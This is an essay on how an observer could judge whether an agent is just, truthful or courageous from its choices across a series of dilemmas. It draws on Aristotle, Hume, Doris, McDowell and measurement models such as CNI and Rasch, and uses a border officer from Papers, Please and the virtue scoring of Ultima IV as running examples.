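# Judging whether an agent is virtuous from its choices across a series of ethical dilemmas

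## What it means to call an agent just, truthful or courageous

A virtue, such as justice, truthfulness or courage, is a lasting good trait of character that shows in what someone does, feels and counts as a reason for acting. Nobody can observe a virtue directly, so calling someone just or brave is an inference, usually from their choices. Philosophers have argued about this inference since Aristotle. Psychologists began testing it in the 1920s, and people who want to build machines with something like virtues now face it too.

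In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) ask how an observer would come to judge that a player, X, is virtuous. They suggest that the observer watches X respond to a series of ethical dilemmas and gets the impression that X is just, truthful or courageous "on a consistent basis". They then turn to designing a game for training artificial agents, and say little about what would justify that impression.

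An ethical dilemma, in their sense, is a choice in which the agent must give up one thing of value for another. They prefer everyday conflicts, such as those between what is good for an individual and what is good for a group. They set aside extreme cases such as the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Everyday conflicts also suit an observer better because the same agent is likely to face them repeatedly.

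### The officer at the border

Vishwanath and colleagues take their main example from *Papers, Please*, a 2013 video game by Lucas Pope. The player is an immigration officer in a fictitious country, Arstotzka, who checks travelers' documents and decides whom to admit. The officer earns a salary for correct decisions and is penalized for mistakes. The salary pays for rent and the household, and if the money runs short, the officer's family goes hungry and falls ill, and eventually someone dies. Some travelers who have no right to enter offer bribes, and some of these travelers may be spies for revolutionaries.

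Vishwanath and colleagues sketch a simplified version in which the officer moves between an office, a restaurant and a home and has eight possible actions, including accepting or rejecting a bribe, feeding the family or not, and heating the home or not. The choices about bribes involve honesty, while those about food and heating involve compassion.

Suppose an officer has turned down twenty bribes in a row while their family needed the money. The officer may care about applying the same rule to everyone in the queue, or may be afraid of the inspector, suspect that the bribes are a trap, or hope for promotion. The people offering the bribes would see the same refusals in each case.

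### Just acts and just people

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes a just act from a just person while answering a puzzle. He holds that people become just by doing just acts, but if they are already doing just acts, it seems they must already be just. He replies that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or because another person supplied it, and is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge. Being virtuous requires more than such knowledge. The product of a craft can be good whatever the state of its maker, but a person who does a just act may not be just.

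He therefore sets three conditions on the agent:

1. The agent knows what it is doing.
2. The agent chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. The act proceeds from "a firm and unchangeable character".

An officer who returns an envelope, thinking that the traveller mislaid it, fails the first condition, which requires knowing that it is a bribe. An officer who refuses a bribe to impress a superior fails the second. One who refuses today because of a good mood, but would take the money on a worse day, fails the third.

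An observer sees only the act and has to infer the three conditions, some of which are easier to establish than others. Knowledge is the easiest, since a traveller can make the offer so plainly that nobody could miss it. Firmness shows over time, so a series of dilemmas is better evidence of it than a single one. The reason for the choice is the hardest to establish, because a thousand refusals out of respect for justice and a thousand out of fear of prison produce the same log. This is a problem because Aristotle thinks that knowledge matters little to having a virtue, while the other two conditions count for everything.

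He also says that the second and third conditions result from doing just acts often. The refusals that an observer collects as evidence may therefore also be making the agent more just. The officer's character may have changed somewhat between the first refused bribe and the twentieth, but an observer who pools all twenty refusals assumes it hasn't.

The virtues govern different things. In Book V, Aristotle takes justice to be the state that makes people do what is just and wish for it. He describes courage as concerned with fear and confidence, and places it between cowardice and rashness. Truthfulness, as he describes it, is narrower than honesty in general and lies between boasting and mock modesty. X's twenty refusals may be relevant to judging whether X is just, but they provide almost no evidence about courage if every traveller who offered money was timid.

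Present-day virtue ethicists define the trait more broadly still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deep-seated disposition to notice, expect, value, feel, desire, choose and react in characteristic ways. Someone who deals honestly only because honesty is the best policy, or from fear of getting caught, does not yet act as an honest person does. The honest person treats "that would be dishonest" as a reason in itself, and this attitude also shows in things like choosing honest friends or not finding stories of successful swindles funny. Because the trait has so many aspects, the entry calls it "reckless" to attribute a virtue on the basis of one action, or even a series of similar actions, especially without knowing the agent's reasons.

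If the warning about a series of similar actions is right, an observer who has seen X refuse twenty bribes would learn little from a twenty-first refusal and more from how X talks about a colleague who takes bribes.

Aristotle also writes in Book VII that people who lack self-control do unjust things but are not unjust people. On this view, X could accept one bribe on a night when a child is feverish without being corrupt. Whether X later regrets the bribe is further evidence, because Aristotle says that someone who lacks self-control tends to regret the act, while someone with a settled vice stands by it.

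### Doing right against the grain

Even if X passes every test of conduct, Aristotle would still want to know what X desires. He says that neither the temperate person, who has the virtue that concerns bodily pleasure, nor the continent, or self-controlled, person ever acts against reason for the sake of such pleasures. But the self-controlled person has to resist bad desires, which the temperate person lacks. Later virtue ethicists have adapted this distinction to the virtues generally. For example, one officer might refuse every bribe while longing for the money, and another might refuse every bribe without wanting it. Since both always refuse, we could not tell them apart even from a longer record of their choices.

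Aristotle tells his readers to treat the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as a sign of character, and he counts as brave the person who stands firm gladly, or at least without pain. An observer could watch for hesitation or resentment as the agent acts.

That sign is easy to misread, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on the philosopher Philippa Foot to argue that it matters what makes a good act hard. Suppose a very poor woman sees someone drop a full purse. Returning it is especially admirable if her poverty is what makes it hard, but she falls short of full virtue if it is hard because she is tempted to keep what isn't hers. At the border post, X's family is cold and hungry. X's distress at turning the money away may come from greed, or it may come from love of the family, which is no defect of character. An observer who marks X down for hesitating could be penalising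 compassion.

Obstinacy can also look like firmness. Aristotle describes obstinate people as holding to their opinions because they enjoy winning arguments and hate losing them. Self-controlled people resist appetite but yield to good reasons, whereas obstinate people resist reasons and are often led by their pleasures. He also mentions Neoptolemus, a character in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, whom Ulysses persuades to lie and who then abandons the plan because he finds truth noble. If Neoptolemus were scored on whether he kept his resolutions, this would count as a failure. An agent's most truthful choice may therefore be one that breaks with its earlier choices, and a perfectly consistent record may hide obstinacy.

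### Why acts count as evidence at all

Even if the same choices can come from such different states of mind, David Hume thinks people have nothing better from which to judge character. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that people who praise an action are really praising the motive behind it: "The external performance has no merit." But they can't look into another mind, so they treat actions as signs of motive. He concludes that they should stop blaming someone for failing to act if they learn that the person had the right motive but was prevented by a circumstance they didn't know about.

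Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, says that an action is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of "durable principles of the mind", so a passing motive is not enough. He says that inquiries into morals should never rest on a single action, and that actions indicate character better than words do, or even wishes and sentiments. This is a reason to watch X at the counter rather than give X a questionnaire about honesty. But actions can still mislead. Hume describes a person who feels no gratitude but performs grateful acts from a sense of duty, either to acquire the feeling by practice or to hide its absence from himself. X could be deceived about X's own motives in the same way, which limits what an interview can establish.

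Hume also considers a case very like the officer's. He argues that goodwill towards the other party cannot be the original motive for justice, and one of his counterexamples is a man in need who has urgent reasons to get something for his family. Goodwill would fail to restrain him, yet justice still binds him. Similarly, if X's honesty rested only on goodwill towards the people whom bribery harms, need at home should overwhelm it. X's continued refusal therefore makes that explanation less likely. It makes a regard for justice itself more likely, and Hume accepts such a regard as sufficient reason in people with a civilised upbringing. But it also makes fear of punishment more likely, and the dilemma as it stands does not help an observer tell which of the two motivates X.

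A virtue can also exist without leaving any signs. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", Hume writes, and people esteem a person's good character even when he is in a dungeon and cannot act on it. An officer at a quiet post whom no traveller has ever offered money may be as just as X, but there is no evidence either way.

### Stability and consistency

Words like "firm" and "durable" are hard to check against a log of choices. John Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, makes them more exact. A character trait is a lasting disposition to think, feel and act in certain ways when circumstances call for it. Doris concentrates on the behaviour, and begins with a conditional: if a person has the trait, that person will show the relevant behaviour in the relevant conditions. Read strictly, one lapse would refute the attribution, which is too harsh.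 So he makes it a matter of probability:

$$P(\text{relevant behaviour} \mid \text{trait, relevant conditions}) = p$$

where *p* is markedly above chance. Doris concedes that "markedly" is imprecise and says that no general figure exists. Loyalty may demand something close to unfailing performance, while a compassionate person may need to take up only a certain share of the opportunities to help. He expects the bar for virtues to be higher than for ordinary personality traits.

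He then distinguishes two kinds of regularity. *Stability* means that the person reliably shows the trait when the same kind of situation recurs. *Consistency*, or cross-situational consistency, means that the person reliably shows it in different kinds of situations, including some that make it difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates both with temperance. A diner who eats moderately on every visit to a restaurant shows stability. To show consistency, the diner would also have to be moderate at home and at airports, in company and alone, and in drinking as well as eating.

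Doris points out that stability does not entail consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells friends the truth but reliably lies to parents and teachers. That person may be stable with each audience, but few would call them honest.

A *global* trait shows itself across widely different situations, while a *local* trait is confined to a narrow kind of situation. X's twenty refusals are good evidence of stability, but they all took place at one desk and involved cash from strangers, so they fit a local trait just as well as a global one. To show a global trait, X would also have to be honest elsewhere, such as in reports to a superior or dealings with a landlord. Doris accepts that people have local traits but doubts that most have global virtues, a view known as situationism.

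Even global consistency would not be enough for virtue. Doris gives the example of a Nazi whom nobody can bribe to spare Jews. He repeatedly acts on his principles against his financial interest, but those principles are monstrous. When offered a bribe, he and X both refuse it.

An observer therefore has to settle what justice requires at the border before counting any refusals. The observer then needs dilemmas in which a just officer and a merely cautious one would choose differently, and has to check whether X's answers stay consistent when a situation recurs and when it changes. After that, the observer must decide how many answers are enough and how varied they must be, work out what values the pattern suggests, and rule out fear, reward and reputation as other explanations. Only then can the observer give a verdict on X, and it should claim no more than the situations covered.

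## Deciding which responses count as virtuous

To count an agent's just choices, we must first decide what justice requires of the agent in each case. The crudest method is to list kinds of act and give each a fixed number of points. Richard Garriott's computer game *Ultima IV* (1985) does this for eight virtues, including honesty, compassion, justice and valor. The player's main task is to become an Avatar, a model of all eight.

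### A game that keeps score

Each virtue has its own running score. As Ultima Codex's *Karma* explains, the scores start at 50 or somewhat higher, and the player has to bring every one of them to the maximum of 100. An act on the list changes the score by a set amount:

$$\text{new score} = \min(100,\ \text{old score} + \text{points for the act})$$

Ultima Codex's *Ultima IV walkthrough* lists the points players gain or lose for their actions. A player gains two points of justice for dealing honestly with a woman who sells ingredients for spells and loses ten for cheating her. The player also loses three points of justice for attacking a creature that isn't evil and one for stealing a chest. Killing an evil enemy adds either one point of valor or none, at random, and running away from an enemy removes two.

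Zagal (2009) points out in *Ethically Notable Videogames* that the net effect of many separate acts is what counts, so one good deed is not enough. But this also means that five honest purchases cancel one fraud. A player could cheat the blind woman who sells the ingredients on every sixth visit without the justice score ever falling for long, though nobody who knew about this would call the player just.

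The game hides the numbers, which makes it harder to play for points. But players have since worked out the rules. Jimmy Maher's history of the game, *Ultima IV*, mentions that they can raise compassion to the maximum by giving money to the same beggar repeatedly. At two points a gift, a player who starts at 50 needs 25 gifts. The size of the gift may not matter either. In the Nintendo console version, a single gold piece earns as much compassion as a fortune, according to TASVideos' *Character selection*.

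The tally does not record why the player gave the money, whether the enemy was too strong to fight, or what else the player could have done. Adding more acts to the list would not fix this, because the same kind of act can be virtuous in one case and not in another.

### Where the obvious score is wrong

A workable definition of justice at X's post is a settled disposition to give all travelers what they are owed and to treat like cases alike. The familiar fault is partiality, such as waving through friends or people who pay. The opposite fault is applying a rule literally to people it was never meant for.

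Suppose the rules tell X to turn away anyone whose permit has expired, so that nobody can dodge a fresh security check. One traveler's permit ran out while she was in the post's own quarantine hut, with guards watching her the whole time. Turning her away follows the rule and would earn a point on a simple list. But the reason for the rule does not apply to her, so an officer who sends her back treats unlike cases alike. Vishwanath and colleagues note that *Papers, Please* lets the officer bend rules for humane reasons, and they class this under fairness. A corrupt officer would also describe favours as humane exceptions, so the observer has to know what the rule is for to tell the two apart.

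Truthfulness needs a broader definition here than Aristotle's, which covers only how people present themselves. An observer might define it as being ready to say what is true and to leave others with an accurate picture of what they need to know. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, point out that people can deceive by choosing true statements that mislead. If X tells a traveler that "most people get through by evening", knowing that this traveler won't, an observer who counts only lies would miss the deception.

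The opposite fault is telling truths that nobody needed to hear, or telling them cruelly. Suppose a traveler's medical certificate shows that she is dying, and X reads it aloud in front of her young son. It is hard to see this as an expression of a virtue, even though every word is true and the obvious score is a point for truthfulness. The philosopher John McDowell (1979) gives a reason in *Virtue and Reason*, using kindness as his example. Sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong because another person's rights are at stake, and a kind person has to recognize when this is so. If a virtue leads only to right conduct, then kindness requires a sense of fairness. By the same reasoning, truthfulness requires enough kindness to see when telling the truth can wait.

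X's remark was still honest in the everyday sense. An act can be honest without showing the virtue of honesty, so the observer has to decide which of the two to score. Honesty in the everyday sense is easier to judge. As Sun and Schwitzgebel observe, Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for someone hidden in your house, and many philosophers think he was mistaken, but both sides agree that it would be a lie.

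Courage is a readiness to face danger when something worth the risk is at stake. Its opposing faults are cowardice and rashness. If X charges at a gunman whom the guards have already disarmed and pinned down, X may face little danger and certainly achieves nothing. If the gunman is still armed but the guards have him covered, X takes a real risk for nothing, and a score for "confronted an armed attacker" would reward rashness. *Ultima IV* makes the reverse mistake by deducting valor when the player runs from an unwinnable fight.

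Courage also requires the agent to believe there is danger. An officer who picks up a suitcase containing a bomb, thinking it is full of clothes, is unlucky rather than brave, but one who carries a suitcase of clothes out of a crowded hall, thinking it contains a bomb, may be very brave. McDowell's account helps explain why. He says a virtuous person acts for a reason they are aware of, so people who call a lioness courageous for defending her cubs do so only by courtesy.

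He adds that brave people are aware of the danger and care about surviving, but in the situation they face, they do not see the danger as a reason to run. He calls this "silencing". If they simply calculated that duty outweighs danger, he thinks, nobody could distinguish courage from mere self-control. To someone across the hall, an officer who is brave in this way would look much like one who had not noticed the danger.

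An observer therefore has to find out what X believed before scoring anything as courage. Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about Errors*, makes a similar complaint about the experiments that sceptics cite against character traits. He argues that they ignore how the subjects understood the situation, and that some measure behaviour only marginally connected with the trait.

### Why the mean is not a midpoint

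Each of these virtues lies between faults, as in Aristotle's doctrine of the mean, which holds that a virtue is a middle state between too much of something and too little. Vishwanath and colleagues apply the idea to machines, suggesting that a robot with artificial bravery, perhaps for search and rescue, would be disposed to balance risky choices against safe ones.

The right amount of risk for a robot searching a building depends on whether the building is empty or a child is trapped inside, so courage can't be fixed at 5 on a scale from cowardice at 0 to rashness at 10. Jeffrey and Beary (2022), in *Against Reductivist Character Realism*, show the difficulty with a story about temperance. The monk John Cassian visited a hermit in the Egyptian desert who pressed him to eat. When Cassian said he was full, the hermit replied that he had already shared meals with six visitors that day and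 was still hungry. The hermit usually fasted strictly, and he broke his fast out of hospitality. Judged only by how much he ate, he would count as a glutton, yet Cassian tells the story because he admires the hermit's self-command.

A defender of scoring could rewrite the standard so that a temperate person eats "the appropriate amount". Jeffrey and Beary reply that this doesn't solve the problem, since the appropriate amount is whatever a temperate person would eat in the circumstances. They think that anyone who defines a trait by a list of smaller dispositions must either mention the trait in the list, which makes the definition circular, or leave it out and get some cases wrong.

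They test this on the philosopher Christian Miller's careful definition of generosity, which requires, among other things, that generous people give away something they value. Sergio, an imaginary restaurant owner, looks generous but fails this requirement, because he cares little for luxuries and plans his giving so that he never gives up much at once. Mrs Jellyby, in Dickens's *Bleak House*, seems to meet the definition, but few readers would call her generous, because she devotes herself to a philanthropic project in Africa while her own children go hungry.

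Some list might still work despite such cases, since someone could add a clause to cover Sergio and another to cover Mrs Jellyby. But an observer who keeps adding clauses is using a sense of what generosity is to correct the list, and so isn't using the list to decide the hard cases.

### McDowell's case against a rulebook for virtue

McDowell thinks nobody could finish the list. He argues that however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them, and not necessarily because that person had changed their mind. In *Ultima V*, the next game in the series, a tyrant called Blackthorn turns the eight virtues into laws, a caricature of the attempt to write such rules. According to the Ultima wiki on Fandom, under his law of valor anyone who refuses to fight to the death when challenged faces banishment as a coward.

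McDowell argues that a finite run of correct answers can't reveal a mental mechanism that guarantees the next one. He is answering the objection that being just means being consistent, which means following a rule, even if nobody has managed to write it down. His example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything this person wrote up to 1000 fitted the ordinary understanding of the instruction, but it also fitted whatever understanding produced 1004.

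McDowell accepts that people are right to expect 1002 from their friends. But he thinks this confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and that stating the rule does not remove the need for that sense. If arithmetic depends on it, we can't object to judgements about justice because they depend on it too.

This is a good reply to the claim that there must be a hidden rule, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. For that, McDowell relies mostly on how implausible a complete code looks. Even the weaker conclusion, that there need not be a rule, is a problem for an observer. McDowell follows Aristotle in saying that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. An observer with a decent set of rules might therefore score most of X's ordinary working day correctly but misjudge the unusual cases, and a series of dilemmas is likely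 to contain many of them.

It also changes what consistency looks like. Suppose X admits the woman from quarantine and then turns away a man whose permit expired on the same day. In McDowell's terms, X has noticed a different salient fact in each case, meaning the fact that matters most for what to do. A log that records only "expired permit" would leave those facts out, so the two decisions would look like favouritism. Another officer might turn both travellers away because the difference never registered, so a uniform log doesn't establish that an officer's decisions were just.

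### Agreement without a complete rule

McDowell argues that the lack of a complete rulebook doesn't mean that anyone can call any decision just. Children learn to use moral words from a few examples and some talk about why each one counts, then apply them to new cases roughly as their teachers would, without being given a formula. People who disagree about a hard case can still describe it in a way that brings out a feature the other person has missed, or discuss what the concept is for. These arguments sometimes persuade people, though they don't compel agreement as a mathematical proof does.

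So an observer could describe X's cases in detail to several judges and ask what a just officer would do. The judges would probably agree about the woman from quarantine once they knew why her permit had expired. If they still disagreed about a case after discussing it, the observer could leave it unscored.

There is some evidence that people agree at a more general level, about which traits matter morally. Sun and Schwitzgebel report that students at two American universities gave almost identical ratings of how relevant different traits are to morality (a correlation of 0.98). They rated compassion, honesty and fairness high, and sociability and creativity low. But agreeing that fairness matters is much easier than agreeing about who was fair, and students in one country have similar upbringings in many ways. People can also agree and be wrong. Most people in some societies once accepted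 slavery, and a panel of judges from one of them might have agreed unanimously on a wrong answer about how slaves should be treated.

### Fixed and flexible criteria

Sun and Schwitzgebel call criteria fixed if the observer writes them down in advance and flexible if judges decide what counts. A fixed measure of honesty might count how often X reports the takings correctly. A flexible one might ask X's colleagues, "How honest is X?", and let them decide what honesty includes. Sun and Schwitzgebel set out four conceptual requirements for measuring a person's overall moral goodness, which are hard to meet with either kind of criteria.

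| Requirement | Fixed criteria | Flexible criteria |
|---|---|---|
| General facts exist about how good people are | One standard for everyone may ignore local customs and unusual details | Judges who know the setting can allow for these, but outsiders may not |
| The measure identifies what is morally good or bad | The researcher's theory, or the common opinion behind the list, may be wrong | Each judge may be wrong, and in a different way |
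| The measure weighs the parts of morality correctly | The researcher has to choose weights, and there may be no exact ones | Each judge chooses weights, usually without stating them |
| The measure applies clearly and consistently across people and time | Everyone can see what it counts, but the same act may mean different things in different places | It is unclear what lies behind a rating, and two judges may have rated different things |

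Fixed criteria can count people as dishonest for doing what their culture considers right. For example, a researcher might count it as dishonest if someone finds a wallet and doesn't email the owner. But Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that people in some collectivist cultures may think it more honourable to keep the wallet safe until the owner comes back for it.

The opening of *Ultima IV* has the same weakness. A fortune teller asks the player to imagine being an envoy whose host agrees to a treaty but insults the envoy's country at dinner. The player can "valiantly" bear the slurs or "justly" demand an apology. A player might well think it braver to confront a powerful host, but the game would record that answer as a preference for justice over valor. Garriott tested the questions on about twenty people at his company, who first ranked the eight virtues by importance from short descriptions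 he gave them, then answered the questions a week later. According to Maher, who quotes him, the results matched exactly for all but two people, who each had just two virtues swapped. This is impressive, but the staff had read Garriott's own descriptions, and the test only compared what they said they valued with what they chose in a quiz, so it couldn't show whether any of them was brave.

Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that a purely flexible measure of overall goodness is untenable and that fixed measures are better, although they doubt that any measure would satisfy most theorists. They also describe mixed measures. For X, a researcher could first define truthfulness to cover misleading statements as well as lies, and then ask judges who know the post whether a particular remark misled anyone. Other people could then check the definition, although it would not settle every case.

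### One virtue or all of them

Sun and Schwitzgebel think that specific traits such as honesty and compassion are easier to measure than overall goodness, though still hard. They rate every major conceptual problem with measuring overall goodness as less serious for these two traits. One reason is that people disagree less about what honesty and compassion mean. Whether it is wrong to underreport income to the government may depend on the government, but underreporting is less honest than reporting accurately.

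The other reason is that measuring overall goodness requires more weighing than measuring a single virtue. Suppose overall goodness consisted of compassion, honesty, fairness and purity, and each had four parts. Someone measuring honesty would have to weigh its four parts against one another, for example truth-telling against not stealing. Someone measuring overall goodness would have to do this for all four virtues and then weigh the virtues against each other. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether a stingy but fair person is better than a generous one who plays favourites, and there may be no exact answer.

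Adding up points for each response can be wrong even when judging a single virtue. One suggestion is that a single case of fabricated data may be enough to show that a scientist lacks honesty in research, while a single failure of compassion may not show that someone lacks compassion. A points system could give fraud a very large penalty, but if only the total matters, enough honest days would still make up for it.

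McDowell concludes from his argument about kindness and fairness that nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all. If he is right, an observer can't certify that X is truthful without also checking whether X is kind and just, and measuring one virtue becomes nearly as hard as measuring overall goodness. Many philosophers reject this unity of the virtues, and some think a person can be courageous without being compassionate. An observer who doesn't want to take sides can say that X deals honestly with travelers without saying that X fully possesses the virtue of truthfulness.

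### A cause or a sum

Even with good definitions, it is unclear what a high score for justice would measure. Sun and Schwitzgebel distinguish two models. In a *reflective* model, an underlying trait causes the things that the researcher measures. In a *formative* model, the score only summarises them. Socioeconomic status is usually formative. Researchers compute it from income, education and occupation, so a pay rise increases someone's status without changing their education.

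*Ultima IV* keeps a formative score, meaning that the player's honest purchases raise the total but the total does not cause further honest purchases. Such a sum may be enough for someone who only wants to know how much good X has done at the border. Someone who calls X just in Aristotle's sense is also saying that X's just acts proceed from a firm character. If X refuses bribes because of such a trait, X should also be more likely than other officers to write honest reports and share out the night shifts fairly. A high score that is only a sum gives no reason to expect either.

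Philosophers also disagree about what such an underlying trait would be. Miller holds that a trait is nothing more than a cluster of smaller dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires. Jeffrey and Beary think the trait explains the smaller dispositions. They conclude that on Miller's view, a researcher can start by collecting the small dispositions and then write a test item for each, while on theirs, the researcher starts by defining the trait and asks what would follow from it in each situation. This allows more variation between situations and social roles, so it makes better sense of an officer who admits the woman from quarantine and turns away the next traveler. But it would also make it easy to excuse almost anything X did, unless the observer writes down what a just officer would do in each case before X chooses.

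## Building dilemmas that tell one trait from another

Writing down in advance what an honest officer would do helps only if officers with other traits would do something else. Suppose the police ask X whether a fugitive is hiding in the storeroom. X knows that the man is there and that he is innocent, and a lie would save him, but X tells the truth. X may be honest, may obey anyone in uniform, or may not care what happens to the fugitive, since each of these would lead to the same answer.

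Every dilemma has a drawback as a test because it sets one value against another, so the choice depends on how much the agent cares about both. An agent that puts the truth before someone's safety may care a great deal about truth or very little about safety.

### What a single choice hides

In studies of the trolley dilemma, people with strong psychopathic tendencies are more willing than others to kill one person to save five. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think it unlikely that these people care more about saving lives. They more likely care less about doing harm, but either trait would lead to the same choice in a trolley dilemma.

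Two good qualities can also cancel each other out in a person's choices. In four studies that Gawronski and Ng review, people who saw being moral as central to who they are paid more attention than others to both consequences and norms about harming and helping people. In a trolley dilemma, concern for consequences favours sacrificing the one person, but the norm against killing forbids it. These people could therefore choose the sacrifice about as often as everyone else.

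A second problem is that saving the larger number in the usual trolley dilemmas requires doing something, so a person who simply dislikes intervening looks like a person of principle. Gawronski and Ng compare two cases on a footbridge. In the familiar one, you can push a man off the bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. In the other, the man is already falling into its path, and you can grab his arm, but the five will then die. Someone who protects the man on principle refuses to push him and also grabs his arm, while someone who prefers not to intervene does nothing in both cases. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticizes researchers for habitually labeling "do something" responses utilitarian (aimed at the best overall result) and "do nothing" responses deontological (based on duty). These labels assume the motive that the research should be testing.

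The remedy is to write several versions of a dilemma and vary one thing at a time. In one of Gawronski and Ng's examples, you run a hospital and a student volunteer has caught a rare virus. In two versions, you can stop the virus from spreading only by giving her a drug that will kill her. In the other two, she will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home, which may spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

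Someone who looks only at consequences gives the drug if the virus is deadly and sends her home if it is mild. Someone who looks only at the norms never gives the drug and always sends her home. Someone who prefers inaction does nothing in all four versions.

Few people fit one of these patterns perfectly, so researchers estimate a probability for each. Their CNI model (for consequences, norms and inaction) treats a person as following consequences with probability *C*. Failing that, the person follows the norm with probability *N*, and failing that too, does nothing with probability *I*. For the drug, this gives:

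$$P(\text{give drug} \mid \text{deadly virus}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

$$P(\text{give drug} \mid \text{mild virus}) = (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *C*. If someone would give the drug half the time when the virus is deadly and a fifth of the time when it is mild, *C* is 0.3. The first figure alone would not be enough to determine *C*, because a general readiness to act could also lead someone to give the drug half the time.

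### Four entries in the logbook

The same method can separate honesty from obedience. Suppose X keeps a log of the people the post has detained and knows which entries are true. A superior orders X either to change an entry or to leave it alone. The change would correct a false entry but falsify a true one.

| | Order to change the entry | Order to leave the entry |
|---|---|---|
| **The entry is false** | The honest officer corrects it. The obedient officer corrects it too. | The honest officer corrects it. The obedient officer leaves it. |
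| **The entry is true** | The honest officer leaves it. The obedient officer falsifies it. | The honest officer leaves it. The obedient officer leaves it too. |

The honest officer's choice depends only on whether the entry is true, and the merely obedient officer's choice depends only on the order.

An officer who refuses an order to falsify a true entry isn't necessarily honest. The officer might be lazy, or might enjoy defying superiors. An order to leave a false entry uncorrected exposes the lazy officer, who does nothing, but the defiant officer corrects the entry, as an honest one would. Only an order that an honest person would follow, such as an order to correct a false entry, exposes the defiant officer, who refuses. The set of dilemmas should therefore include cases in which honesty and obedience lead to the same choice, even though they can't separate those two traits.

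Most officers will show a mixture. Suppose the observer runs ten cases of each kind. X corrects all ten false entries when ordered to, and six of ten when ordered to leave them. X falsifies two of ten true entries when ordered to and none otherwise. The observer can compare how much the truth and the orders changed X's behaviour:

$$\text{effect of truth} = \frac{1.0 + 0.6}{2} - \frac{0.2 + 0}{2} = 0.7$$

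$$\text{effect of orders} = \frac{1.0 + 0.2}{2} - \frac{0.6 + 0}{2} = 0.3$$

The truth mattered more to X than the orders did, but the 0.7 doesn't measure how honest X is. A more frightening superior would probably have made the second number larger. X also falsified two records, which may be enough to rule out calling X honest at all.

The set also leaves other explanations open. If every false entry harms a traveller, an officer who corrects entries out of compassion will look honest. The observer can add cases in which the truth hurts someone, such as a wrong birth date that lets a detained boy stay with his mother, but this raises the number of kinds of case from four to eight. Each further motive doubles the number, so separating honesty from five rival motives would take 64. In practice the observer has to pick the rivals most plausible for X, and fear of getting caught will usually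 be among them.

Critics of the CNI model object that participants often disagree with the researchers about which norms and consequences a dilemma involves. Gawronski and Ng reply that the model describes whether people's choices conform to a rule, not whether they had the rule in mind. This is a reasonable defence of a model of behaviour, but a judgement of character also depends on what X believed about the entry and why X changed it.

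### Dilemmas without a right answer

A table like the one above needs a right answer in every box, but some dilemmas have no right answer. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse calls a dilemma irresolvable if there are no moral grounds for favouring one option over the other (discussed in Deslongchamps-Gagnon, 2024, *Arguing for False Moral Dilemmas in Games*). In the video game *The Walking Dead*, for example, zombies seize two of the player's allies, Doug and Carley, and the player has time to save only one. Both are decent people of about the same age with useful skills.

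Hursthouse argues that two virtuous people may resolve such a dilemma differently and both act well. If an observer counted saving Carley as the right answer, a player's score would measure agreement with the observer.

Suppose two travellers collapse at the border with the same illness and the post has one dose of medicine. A just officer could give it to either of them, so the observer should not score the choice. But how X makes the choice may still be informative. Deslongchamps-Gagnon reports Hursthouse's view that a virtuous person in this position hesitates, looks for alternatives, chooses with regret and tries to put right the harm done. An officer who radios the next post for a second dose behaves more like that person than one who hands over the medicine without hesitating.

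If X leaves the boy's false birth date in the log, X may care too little about the truth, or honest people may disagree about what to do in that case. Asking a panel of judges about the case before X sees it can help the observer tell which explanation is right.

### How difficult a case should be

A case with a clear right answer is useless for judging character if almost anyone would choose that answer. If a traveller offers X a single coin just after payday, almost any officer would refuse it. Deslongchamps-Gagnon makes the same point about *Animal Crossing*, a game in which presents are easy to get. Giving one away doesn't test the player's character, whereas honesty is harder for someone who is poor.

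The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, expresses this idea as a formula. It is the simplest of the item-response models, which test designers use to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of a question:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the strength of the person's trait and *b* is the difficulty of the case, on the same scale. When they are equal, the person passes half the time.

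Two officers, Ana and Ben, have θ values of 2 and 0. In an easy case with *b* = −3, Ana refuses the bribe 99.3% of the time and Ben 95.3%. The observer learns almost nothing from a refusal, because it is only 1.04 times as likely from Ana as from Ben. In a harder case with *b* = 1, Ana refuses 73% of the time and Ben 27%, so a refusal is 2.7 times as likely from Ana. In an extremely hard case with *b* = 6, both nearly always take the money, so the observer again learns little from most trials.

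An observer learns more when an officer fails an easy case than when the officer passes one. Ben takes the single coin about 5% of the time and Ana less than 1%, so an officer who takes it is about seven times as likely to be Ben as Ana. An observer might include a few easy cases for this reason, but they will usually be a waste of time because even Ben rarely fails them.

An observer can't tell how hard the cases were from X's answers alone. If X refuses every bribe, X may be very honest or the bribes may have been too small, so the observer needs to know how often other officers refuse the same offers. Using the Rasch model also means assuming that a single trait decides the outcome and that a case is equally difficult for everyone whose trait is equally strong. Neither assumption is safe for dilemmas. The same bribe tempts an officer with a hungry family more than an equally honest one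 with savings.

The reason a case is difficult also matters. If we raised the bribe enough to pay for an operation X's child needs, more officers would accept it. But some judges would then think accepting it was forgivable, or even right, so the case would be less clear as well as more tempting.

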